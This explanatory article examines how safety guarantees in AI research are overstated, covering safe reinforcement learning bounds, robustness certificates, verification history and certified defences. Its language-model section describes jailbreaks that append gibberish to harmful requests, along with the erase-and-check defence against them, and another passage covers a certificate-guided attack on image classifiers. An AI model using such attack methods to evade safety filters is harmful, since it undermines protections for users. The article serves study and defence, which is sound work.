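# Overclaimed guarantees in AI safety and verification papers: how to recognise them

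## What a safety guarantee consists of

A safety guarantee is a statement that a system has some property over a set of situations, under stated assumptions and with a stated certainty. AI researchers publish guarantees for image classifiers, robots that learn by trial and error, ordinary software and, more loosely, chatbots. Titles and abstracts tend to shorten these guarantees to a single word, such as "safe", "certified", "verified" or "provable". The actual result is usually narrower than a newcomer would guess from that word, and writing the guarantee out in full is the quickest way to see how much narrower.

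Reinforcement learning supplies a good example. A program (the agent) acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so as to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds costs, which might stand for collisions or overheating, and a limit on them. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present algorithms with "zero constraint violation", a phrase they put in the subtitle. A stranger to the field would probably take it to mean that nothing goes wrong while the agent learns. What they prove about their main algorithm is this:

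> For any chosen small number δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that the algorithm runs during T episodes of learning, as well as the policy it returns, keeps each expected cost at or below its chosen threshold. This holds if the environment has finitely many states and actions, episodes have a fixed length, and the algorithm starts with a policy whose expected costs are each strictly below their thresholds, together with the values of those costs.

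The guarantee is weaker than it sounds largely because it limits the expected cost, which is an average over chance. If a collision costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1 per episode, a car that crashes in one episode out of ten does not violate the guarantee. A user cannot set the threshold to 0, because the initial policy's expected cost must be strictly below the threshold and costs are never negative.

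At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses at random between the known safe policy and a new candidate, with probabilities that depend on a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy's expected cost is 4 and the candidate's could be as high as 16. The algorithm then picks each policy with probability one half, which brings the average to exactly 10 under the pessimistic estimate. The limit applies only to this average, so in an episode where the candidate is picked, the agent may be following a policy whose own expected cost is well over 10.

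Li and colleagues disclose all the conditions on their guarantee of zero violation. They state in the abstract that it holds "with high probability" and requires a known safe policy with known costs. They also show that zero violation still holds if the policy is known but its costs are not, and that the total violation stays below a constant if neither is known.

### The six parts

Six questions are enough to take a guarantee apart.

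| Part | Question | Answer for Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | What object does the result cover? | The policies that one learning algorithm runs and returns |
| Property | What exactly holds of it? | Expected cost at or below each threshold |
| Situations | Over which inputs or situations? | T learning episodes in a finite environment |
| Assumptions | What has to be true already? | Somebody knows a strictly safe policy and its costs |
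| Certainty | Always, with probability 1 − δ, or on average? | Probability at least 1 − δ, for a cost that is itself an average |
| Evidence | What shows it? | A mathematical proof |

The specification is the precise statement of the property. It deserves the closest reading because the rest of the guarantee concerns only whether the specification holds, not whether it is the right one.

Guarantees offer different degrees of certainty, and the differences are larger than the wording suggests. A single counterexample refutes a claim that something always holds. A high-probability bound, which holds except with a small chance δ, allows counterexamples. With δ = 0.05, one learning run in twenty may break the limit, by any amount. A claim about an average can hold even if bad events occur in every run, as long as good ones balance them. A guarantee can also combine these degrees of certainty,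 as in the lottery above.

It is easy to mistake which system a guarantee covers, because a paper often contains several. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) prove that an idealised version of their learning rule converges to zero cost in finite environments. The rule they actually run is an approximation, which improves safety and reward locally when the directions of improvement for the two are suitably aligned. Their evidence that it works on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, is experimental. The convergence theorem does not cover the trained agents, and Wagner and colleagues keep these claims separate in their abstract.

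### Networks, verifiers and kinds of evidence

Many of the disputed guarantees concern neural networks. A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, and outputs other numbers. In a classifier, the outputs are scores for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, often millions or more, until the answers fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule in a form that a person could check by reading.

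Such functions can be brittle. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. The threat model is the set of alterations the attacker is assumed to be able to make. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual specification of robustness to adversarial examples: for an input c and a size ε, the network must compute the same class for every input within ε of c. This property covers one input and one size of change, so it does not establish robustness around any other input. It also does not require the class to be correct.

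Four kinds of evidence can support a guarantee. One is a mathematical proof, which can cover infinitely many cases at once. But a proof is about a mathematical object, so how far it applies to a machine depends on how well the object describes the machine.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of another program or of a network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Many sound verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute an interval guaranteed to contain the network's true outputs, then check that interval. Suppose that, over all permitted changes to a picture, the score for "stop sign" exceeds every other score by between 0.2 and 0.9. A verifier that computes loose bounds might establish only that the margin lies between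 −0.1 and 1.3. The network is robust, but the verifier cannot prove it because the interval includes negative values. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this outcome as a "don't know" state. Failure to verify an input therefore doesn't show that the network is not robust there, and the share of inputs that a sound but incomplete verifier certifies is a lower bound on the share that are robust.

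Complete methods avoid the "don't know", but they can be slow. The problem is NP-complete for the common kinds of network, so every known method can take explosively longer as the network grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that verification becomes difficult in practice above a few million neurons. A verifier's designers establish soundness on paper, but the actual software can have bugs.

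A statistical certificate is computed from random samples. Randomized smoothing, for instance, classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the vote to compute how much the input could change without changing the answer. This result has a small chance of being wrong.

Finally, a test tries a finite number of cases. One failure disproves the guarantee. If every case passes, the result covers only those cases, unless an argument about how they were chosen justifies extending it to others. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson explains why extrapolating from software tests is risky. A driver can judge from a short trip how a car will handle on a steep hill, but software can run perfectly until one odd combination of circumstances makes it fail.

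These are not in order of strength, because a user may learn less from a proof about a simplified model than from a decent test of the product.

### What counts as an overclaim

An overclaim is a title, abstract or summary that claims more than the theorem, computation or test behind it supports. A theorem with six restrictive assumptions may be weak, but it is a fair claim if the paper states them. If a journalist or a marketing department repeats the conclusion without the assumptions, the paper's claim is still fair, and whoever dropped them is overclaiming. Subtitles are harder to judge because nobody can fit six parts into one. It seems reasonable to forgive a short title when the abstract corrects it, as Li and colleagues' abstract does.

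The Viper microprocessor is an early and unusually well-documented case of a guarantee's conditions being dropped. Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed it in the 1980s for uses such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear plants. Promotional material offered buyers "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". According to another leaflet, the proof extended to the gate-level logic, which describes the chip as elementary circuits.

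In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge set out what her proofs about the chip covered. She had proved that an intermediate model of the chip matched the top-level description of its instructions. But both represented the arithmetic unit by the same unexamined expression, so the proof did not verify the arithmetic. She had also derived the effects of every instruction in a more detailed model, but had not finished comparing them with the top-level description. Clive Pygott, one of the chip's designers, had checked the gate-level design by an elaborate simulation, but Cohn knew of no formal proof at that level. The top-level description omitted what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof based on it could show that resetting works.

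The work uncovered errors in the models, but the chips, which the manufacturers were already building when it began, apparently did not have them. Cohn took this as a sign that the verified models were only loosely connected to the chips being sold. She also noted that a formal theorem states its assumptions explicitly, as the "if" of an if-then statement, while advertising and other informal summaries easily omit them. She proposed that anyone who calls a device verified should name the features left out, the model's level of detail and the working assumptions.

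### The dispute over program proofs, 1979 to 1988

In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) saw the affair as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Computer scientists had already disagreed about this for over a decade.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it, and errors surface along the way, sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs are long, shallow and dull, so nobody will read them or have grounds to believe them. They also raised an objection about specification. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to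 the other must involve an informal step that no proof can cover. They imagined a programmer whose verifier returns "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program is provably correct, but not how reliable or safe it is, or within what limits it will work.

They also wrongly predicted that the message would never appear for a real-life program. Paulson cites seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core that controls everything else on the machine) whose functions its developers have fully verified. Machine checking does much of the work they thought required human readers. The objection about the informal step applies to seL4 as much as to any program written in 1979, because it does not depend on human readers.

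The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program verification* (1988). He held that an algorithm is a logical structure, which we can reason about deductively, whereas a program is a causal model of that structure. In his view, we can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience, so verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

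Ten verification researchers protested to the journal in a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They also accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since he had cited no published claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. Fetzer replied that the idea, if not the phrase, appeared in the writings of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field.

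A conditional claim can lose its condition when someone quotes it. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which reviews the quarrel over what such proofs do and do not cover, the logician Jon Barwise quoted Hoare as holding that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Barwise had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that earlier drafts had marked the omission with an ellipsis.

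Still, some people did hold the view Fetzer attacked. De Millo and colleagues quote the designers of Euclid, a programming language, who said they had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. Leslie Lamport, who had answered the 1979 article in a *Letter to the Editor*, thought the article set up a false choice between sensible engineering and a naive view of verification, but he conceded that the naive view had quite a few proponents.

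The lasting reply is that program verification is applied mathematics. Barwise argued that its theorems are about a mathematical model of the computer, as theorems in physics are about a model of the planets, and are useful to the extent that the model fits. He called the usual error, forgetting that the model is distinct from the thing it models, the "Fallacy of Identification". Fetzer later protested in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so little of the original disagreement remains except over what to promise people.

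Fit depends on more than hardware. John McCarthy's draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), illustrates this with a program that clears aircraft to land. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs by requiring that it not clear a second plane until the first has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question that can be answered from the program's text and the properties of the programming language. Another specification is that the planes land safely. That depends on sensors, radios, obedient pilots, working aircraft and the absence of planes outside the system, so proving it requires a theory of all those things.

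The seL4 developers still test their kernel, although McCarthy said the goal of verification was to do away with testing a program on cases. Gerwin Klein, one of the developers, told Paulson that they test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover, anything to do with timing, and whether the kernel's interface is the one people intended.

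## What a robustness certificate shows

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for one particular input and every other input within a stated distance of it, called the certified radius. Most certificates concern photographs, where each input number is the brightness of one colour at one point. In the usual threat model, the attacker may change any or all of these numbers, as long as the total change is small.

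Researchers turned to certificates because other defences kept failing. A defender would train a network to resist the known attacks, and then someone would invent a new one that broke it. A certificate covers every attack within the radius, including those nobody has invented yet, but readers can easily forget how little else it covers.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It replaces the network's single answer with a vote:

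1. Add random noise to every number in the picture. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and the user chooses its standard deviation, σ.
2. Let the network classify the noisy copy, and repeat this thousands of times with fresh noise.
3. Count the votes. From the count, compute a lower bound pA on the winning class's true share, meaning its share of an endless vote, and an upper bound pB on the runner-up's.
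4. Compute the certified radius, r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. The radius is therefore zero for a tied vote and grows as the vote becomes more lopsided.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies also moves by d, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can change only gradually. The worst case is a flat boundary between the winning class and everything else, with the picture moving straight towards it. The winner's share then falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns positions back into probabilities. The runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The two shares are equal when d = r, so no smaller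 change can overturn the vote. The argument assumes nothing about the network's internals, so smoothing can handle networks too large for most verifiers.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. This is a distance in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over all of them can alter each by only 0.003, which is less than one step (1/255) between the 256 brightness levels that screens usually show. Within the same radius, the attacker could instead change a single number from 0 to 1, but could not turn one black pixel white, because that changes three numbers by 1 each, a distance of 1.73.

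*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* is the standard reference for the method, and later work uses much the same procedure. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives typical settings: 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winning class, another 10,000 to estimate its share of the votes, and a 0.001 chance of error. If pA, the lower bound on that share, is below one half, the classifier abstains. Under these settings, about 9,930 of the 10,000 votes must agree before pA reaches 0.99. Even a unanimous vote raises pA only to about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Adding more noise (a larger σ) raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

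The error chance applies to each certificate separately, so someone who certifies 10,000 pictures at this setting should expect up to about ten false certificates. The certificate also covers only the vote, not the original network. A company that certifies the vote but deploys the plain network to save computing time has no certificate for its product.

### Right answers, tampering and other kinds of change

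Researchers often describe the certified radius as a distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the model's answer was correct. The first theorem in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, is that a certificate of a given size may belong to a correct or an incorrect answer. The certificate therefore does not show whether someone has already tampered with the input.

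Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and assigns every picture the same label with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies every possible picture at a radius of about 0.34, although the classifier is useless. The theorem does little more than spell out the definition of a certificate, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the point may appear obvious. It matters because a deployed system, unlike a laboratory test, has no list of correct labels to compare with.

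The theorem still supports one useful inference. Suppose a picture arrives with a certified radius of 1.16, and the operator knows that no attacker could have moved it by more than 1. The original lies within the certified radius of the picture that arrived, so it would have received the same answer, and any tampering did not change the result. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant against an attacker with a known limit, but operators rarely know the limit.

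To produce a misclassified picture with a certificate of 1.16, an attacker must change the original by at least 1.16 in the L2 norm. Brightening every number in a 224 × 224 picture by a single step of 1/255 is already a change of 1.52, and hardly anyone would notice it. In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein exploited this gap between distance and visibility. They made large but smooth changes, resembling natural shadows, that caused certified classifiers to mislabel pictures and issue "spoofed" certificates for the wrong labels. The theorems behind the certificates still held, since the altered pictures lay outside the originals' radii, but the attack showed that a certificate does not make a picture trustworthy.

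A small radius is also unlikely to cover rotating a photograph by a few degrees, because rotation shifts every edge in the picture and so changes many numbers by a lot. Changing how distance is measured can make a certificate look stronger than it is. Many papers use the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. Cullen and colleagues prove that, for an input of n numbers, an L2 certificate of radius r protects against L∞ changes only up to r divided by the square root of n. In the example above, that limit is 0.003 per number. A change of 8/255 to every number, a common benchmark, is about ten times that limit.

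Certificates can even help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that searches for adversarial examples but skips the space inside each certified radius, which contains none. Once it has found one, it computes the certificate of the misclassified picture, which shows how far the picture can move back towards the original and still be misclassified. Against certified models, the attack found minimal adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. In the hardest setting, on the large ImageNet photograph collection, it produced the smallest change for 54% of the pictures that could be attacked, though it succeeded less often there.

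Everything the attack finds lies outside the certified radius, so the certificates still hold. The attack needs considerable access, including the ability to compute how small changes in the picture affect the vote shares. Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates and vote shares confidential. Secrecy helps only against attackers who lack a copy of the model, since anyone with a copy can compute the certificates. It also makes certificates less useful for reassuring customers, who would have to take them on trust.

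### Certified accuracy

Papers often summarise many certificates as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at a chosen radius. Requiring a correct label keeps the classifier that ignores its input from scoring well. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, that classifier would score 10% up to its certified radius of about 0.34 and 0% beyond that.

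Many of the published figures come from methods other than smoothing. One such method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each number in the picture and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer until it reaches the network's output. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The picture gets a certificate if the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so researchers use certified training, which adjusts the network to keep them narrow.

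A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's output can change as its input moves. If a two-class network answers according to the sign of its score, and a score of 0.6 can change by at most 2 per unit of input distance, then no input change smaller than 0.3 (the certified radius) can flip the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built with such bounds, stresses that each certificate requires only one run of the network. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but it can be so loose that the certified radius is close to zero. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces this problem by building networks from operations that preserve distances, and scales the approach to two billion parameters.

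The figures below come from that paper and two others on certified training: *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network labels correctly.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
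|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per number | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 | 1/255 per number | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 in total (L2) | LipNeXt, extra training data | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
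| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 in total (L2) | LipNeXt, extra training data | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1 in total (L2) | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Ranking these methods by the last column of percentages would be a mistake, because the 81.7% and the 35.84% measure accuracy under different limits on how much a picture can change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so an L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly, alters each by about 0.65/255. The row with 8/255 per number permits changes about twelve times as large. Readers can learn very little from a certified accuracy reported without its radius and norm.

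Out of every 10,000 test pictures, AD-CERT's network labels about 3,600 correctly with a certificate at 8/255 per number and about 1,800 correctly without one. It mislabels the other 4,600 even without an attack. Calling the network "certified" without giving its certified accuracy, about 36%, would be an overclaim.

Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on true robust accuracy. *LiST* (2026) pairs it with an upper bound, accuracy under attack, which may be too high because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. AD-CERT's network has a certified accuracy of 35.84% and keeps 36.69% accuracy under a strong collection of attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies in the narrow range between them.

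Melis and colleagues trained this network with the help of a "teacher" network that had learned from adversarial examples in the ordinary way. The teacher scores 73.55% on unaltered pictures and 41.99% under attack, both higher than its student's scores. Yet the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures they tried within 1,000 seconds. De Palma found much the same with 500 pictures and a similar teacher, which kept 41.62% accuracy under attack but had a certified accuracy of zero. The teachers may well be more robust than the students, but nobody can prove it. Certified training gives up roughly twenty percentage points of ordinary accuracy for a reliable lower bound on accuracy under attack, and whether this is worthwhile depends on the use.

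Progress at the larger radius, 8/255, has been slow. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, basic interval bound propagation (from 2018 or 2019) reaches 35.28% when properly tuned, about half a point less than AD-CERT. SortNet, which uses a special architecture, does better. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) systematically searched the training settings of four methods and also found only marginal gains at this radius since interval bound propagation appeared. At smaller radii, they found larger gains than earlier papers had suggested.

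### From test pictures to future pictures

Each certificate in these tables covers only images that differ from one test image by at most 8/255 in every pixel value. A new photograph, even of the same subject, will usually differ from every test image by far more than that in many pixel values, so none of the existing certificates apply to it. An operator can compute a new certificate for the photograph but cannot tell from it whether the label is correct.

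The percentage is therefore an estimate, like ordinary test accuracy. It carries over to future inputs to the extent that they resemble the test set, and a proof about each test picture doesn't show that they do. A traffic camera, for example, may encounter snow, a new lens or a kind of vehicle missing from the benchmark. Random variation adds some uncertainty even when the source of the pictures stays the same. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports ImageNet results for 500 pictures, every hundredth one in the validation set, because smoothing needs so many runs per picture. With 500 pictures, a measured share near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points.

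Kaulen and colleagues found a more avoidable problem: researchers in this area commonly choose their training settings by looking at results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did so themselves to keep their main results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using separate images to choose the settings. This always gave worse trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy, and they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new data. Melis and colleagues take many of their comparison figures from CTBench, one of the projects that Kaulen and colleagues cite for this practice.

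Barring errors in the verifier or rounding, the certificate for a test picture holds however the researchers chose their settings. Such errors led Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, to tighten the checking of counterexamples. The inflated number is the share of test pictures certified, the figure that appears in the abstract.

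### Certificates for language models

Text has no natural counterpart to slightly brightening every pixel in a picture, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers instead count edits, such as how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an attacker inserts. Insertions matter for chatbots because attackers can add apparent gibberish to the end of a harmful request and get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

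Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a certified defence against such strings, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It relies on a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels prompts harmful or safe. In its simplest form, erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as twenty tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

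The proof is that if an attacker has appended at most twenty tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The procedure must therefore reject the longer prompt if the filter labels the original harmful.

This certificate covers additions of up to twenty tokens at the end of a request that the filter already recognises as harmful. It does not cover longer additions, paraphrases, translations or harmful requests that the filter misses in their plain form. It also does not cover the chatbot's replies, so "LLM safety" in the title is broader than the property proved. The abstract does describe the guarantee more narrowly, as being about whether the filter mistakes harmful prompts for safe ones.

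Kumar and colleagues also give versions for a block of tokens inserted anywhere and for tokens scattered through the prompt. The computation needed for the scattered version grows quickly. For a prompt of 100 tokens, allowing for just three scattered insertions requires 166,751 checks.

Like the classifier that ignores its input, a filter that labels every prompt harmful would get a perfect certificate against these attacks, but it would make the chatbot unusable. Even a decent filter has twenty-one chances to wrongly flag a safe prompt in the simplest version of the procedure. A fair report must therefore give the rate at which the procedure rejects safe prompts alongside the certified figure.

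### Are small changes worth certifying?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend this research against the complaint that real attackers do not keep their changes within a small distance of the original input. (The ℓp norms are the family of distance measures that includes L2 and L∞.) They argue that a small distance can be defined precisely, while "looks the same to a person" cannot, and that robustness to small changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. A more realistic attacker, who can make any inconspicuous change, can choose a tiny one, so a model that fails against tiny changes also fails against this attacker.

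That reasoning seems sound for an attacker who controls the file, such as someone uploading an image to get past a content filter. It is less convincing for a camera on a car. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can greatly change part of the scene but cannot adjust every pixel value in the resulting picture. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the usual threat model gives attackers too little freedom in one respect and too much in another. For the car, resisting arbitrary tiny changes may be desirable, but it isn't obviously a minimum requirement.

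The argument also supports robustness more directly than it supports certification. The teacher networks described above may meet the requirement on many pictures without anyone being able to prove it. Proof is useful because measured accuracy under attack depends on which attacks exist at the time of the test. A certificate remains valid when someone publishes a better attack, which is probably the strongest reason to want one for a system that must stay in service for years.

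The main practical objection to certified robustness is that it lowers accuracy. Mangal and colleagues reply that, in theory, the two need not conflict as long as pictures of different classes are far enough apart, and they consider Lipschitz methods the most promising approach. Hu and colleagues' results give this some support. On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, their largest model reached 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, up from 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz model. But it still misclassifies about 59% of unaltered pictures, so the approach remains some way from practical use at that radius.

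Mangal and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "certified defence": training against a bound on the worst case, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, and checking each input as it arrives and abstaining when the check fails. Only the last gives an operator a guarantee about the current input. A paper that reports just the first two has not shown that anyone runs the check in deployment.

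Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. But they expect users to read "guarantee" as general protection and neglect other precautions, which could leave those users less secure overall. They call for research on how the wording affects users' expectations.

Careful researchers sometimes use the broader wording. Kaulen and colleagues, whose paper is largely about correcting inflated results, write in their impact statement that certified training is used to obtain "provably safe neural networks", although they add that their findings may not carry over to other threat models. They verify that a label stays correct under small changes to a particular picture. Brau and colleagues write of guaranteed "stability" instead, which is much closer to what is proved.

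## Average costs, probabilities and loose bounds in safe reinforcement learning

A robustness certificate covers one input at a time. Guarantees for learning agents usually cover an average over many episodes. Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses the same mathematical framework, the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of:

- the states the agent can be in and the actions it can take
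- the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action
- a reward for every step
- a cost for every step, such as 1 for touching a hazard and 0 otherwise
- a limit, d, on the expected total cost

In symbols, a policy π satisfies the constraint if

J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

where C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps and E is the expected value. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint. A problem can also have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit.

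### What a limit on average cost allows

Suppose a robot's episodes last 1,000 steps and it incurs a cost of 1, without discounting, for each step it spends in a forbidden zone. In 2.5% of episodes it stays in the zone the whole time, and in the rest it never enters. Its mean cost is 0.025 × 1,000 = 25, which meets a limit of 25, the usual limit in the Safety Gymnasium tasks according to Wagner and colleagues. A robot that spends 25 steps in the zone in every episode also meets this limit.

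The limit restricts how often high-cost episodes can occur, but it allows a violation in every episode. At most 2.5% of episodes can have a cost of 1,000, and at most 25% can have a cost of 100 or more.

Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 counts for less than 0.007. If a robot stays out of the forbidden zone for 500 steps and then spends the next 500 in it, at a cost of 1 per step, its discounted cost is only about 0.65. Papers often state the constraint with discounting but report test results without it, as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) does. A theorem about the discounted cost may therefore guarantee little about the reported costs.

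Limiting an average is sensible for some costs. Wagner and colleagues give the examples of wear and tear and of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. They object to using a positive limit when any violation would be catastrophic. Setting d to 0 solves this problem in theory, because costs are never negative and so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. Training an agent to meet that limit is much harder.

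Some descriptions of the framework make it sound stricter than it is. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems from industrial planning, says that it requires a policy "to remain within a set of safe outcomes at all times", but the framework doesn't require this when the limit is positive.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced CPO, a method that later papers still use as a standard comparison. In the abstract, they promise "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", where an iteration is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. But in their discussion of related work, they drop the important qualifier "near" and write that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training".

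The main difficulty is predicting what a new policy will cost before running it. CPO does this using data from the old policy:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the cost advantage of each action, meaning how much it would add to expected future cost if the agent took it once and then went back to the old policy.
3. Predict a candidate policy's cost by averaging the advantages of its actions over the states that the old policy visited, dividing by 1 − γ and adding the old policy's cost.
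4. Among the candidates whose predicted cost is at most d, and which differ from the old policy by at most δ, choose the one with the highest predicted reward.

The difference in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The prediction in step 3 can be wrong because a policy that acts differently also ends up in different states. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If step 4 has a solution, the new policy's true cost satisfies

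J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the largest amount by which the new policy's choice of action, in any one state, changes expected future cost.

Wagner and colleagues ran CPO with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Suppose ε is 1, so in some state the new policy's choice adds the equivalent of one violating step. The added term is then 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. With d = 25, the theorem guarantees only that the cost will stay below about 1,425. But if no step can cost more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100, which is what a robot would reach by staying in the forbidden zone forever.

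This bound is vacuous, meaning it is so loose that we learn nothing new from it. It is even looser with the settings Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments (γ = 0.995), where the added term is about 5,600 times ε and the highest possible cost is 200.

The bound is informative only if ε is small. With γ = 0.99 and d = 25, it drops below 100 when ε is less than about 0.054. Guaranteeing an overshoot of at most a tenth of the limit requires ε below 0.0018. But if there is even one state in which the new policy is ten percentage points more likely to pick an action that costs one extra violating step, ε is at least 0.1 and the added term is at least 140. Restricting the policy change to δ doesn't prevent this, because δ limits an average over the states the robot visits, whereas ε is a maximum over all states, including ones it almost never reaches.

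Taking smaller steps would also tighten the bound, but it would make learning much slower. If ε is 1, guaranteeing an overshoot of at most 10 requires a δ of about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times smaller than the usual setting. Each update would then change the policy's parameters by roughly 1/140 as much.

Achiam and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They describe a stricter update that includes the error term in the constraint and therefore satisfies the limit exactly, provided the initial policy does. Because it would take "too-small steps in practice", they propose CPO as an approximation. The program they ran approximates CPO itself. It treats rewards and costs as linear near the current policy and estimates their slopes from samples. If it finds no permitted update, it updates the policy only to reduce the cost. The theorem does not cover the errors that these shortcuts introduce, so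 in most of their experiments Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin by including a predicted risk of entering an unsafe state soon in the cost.

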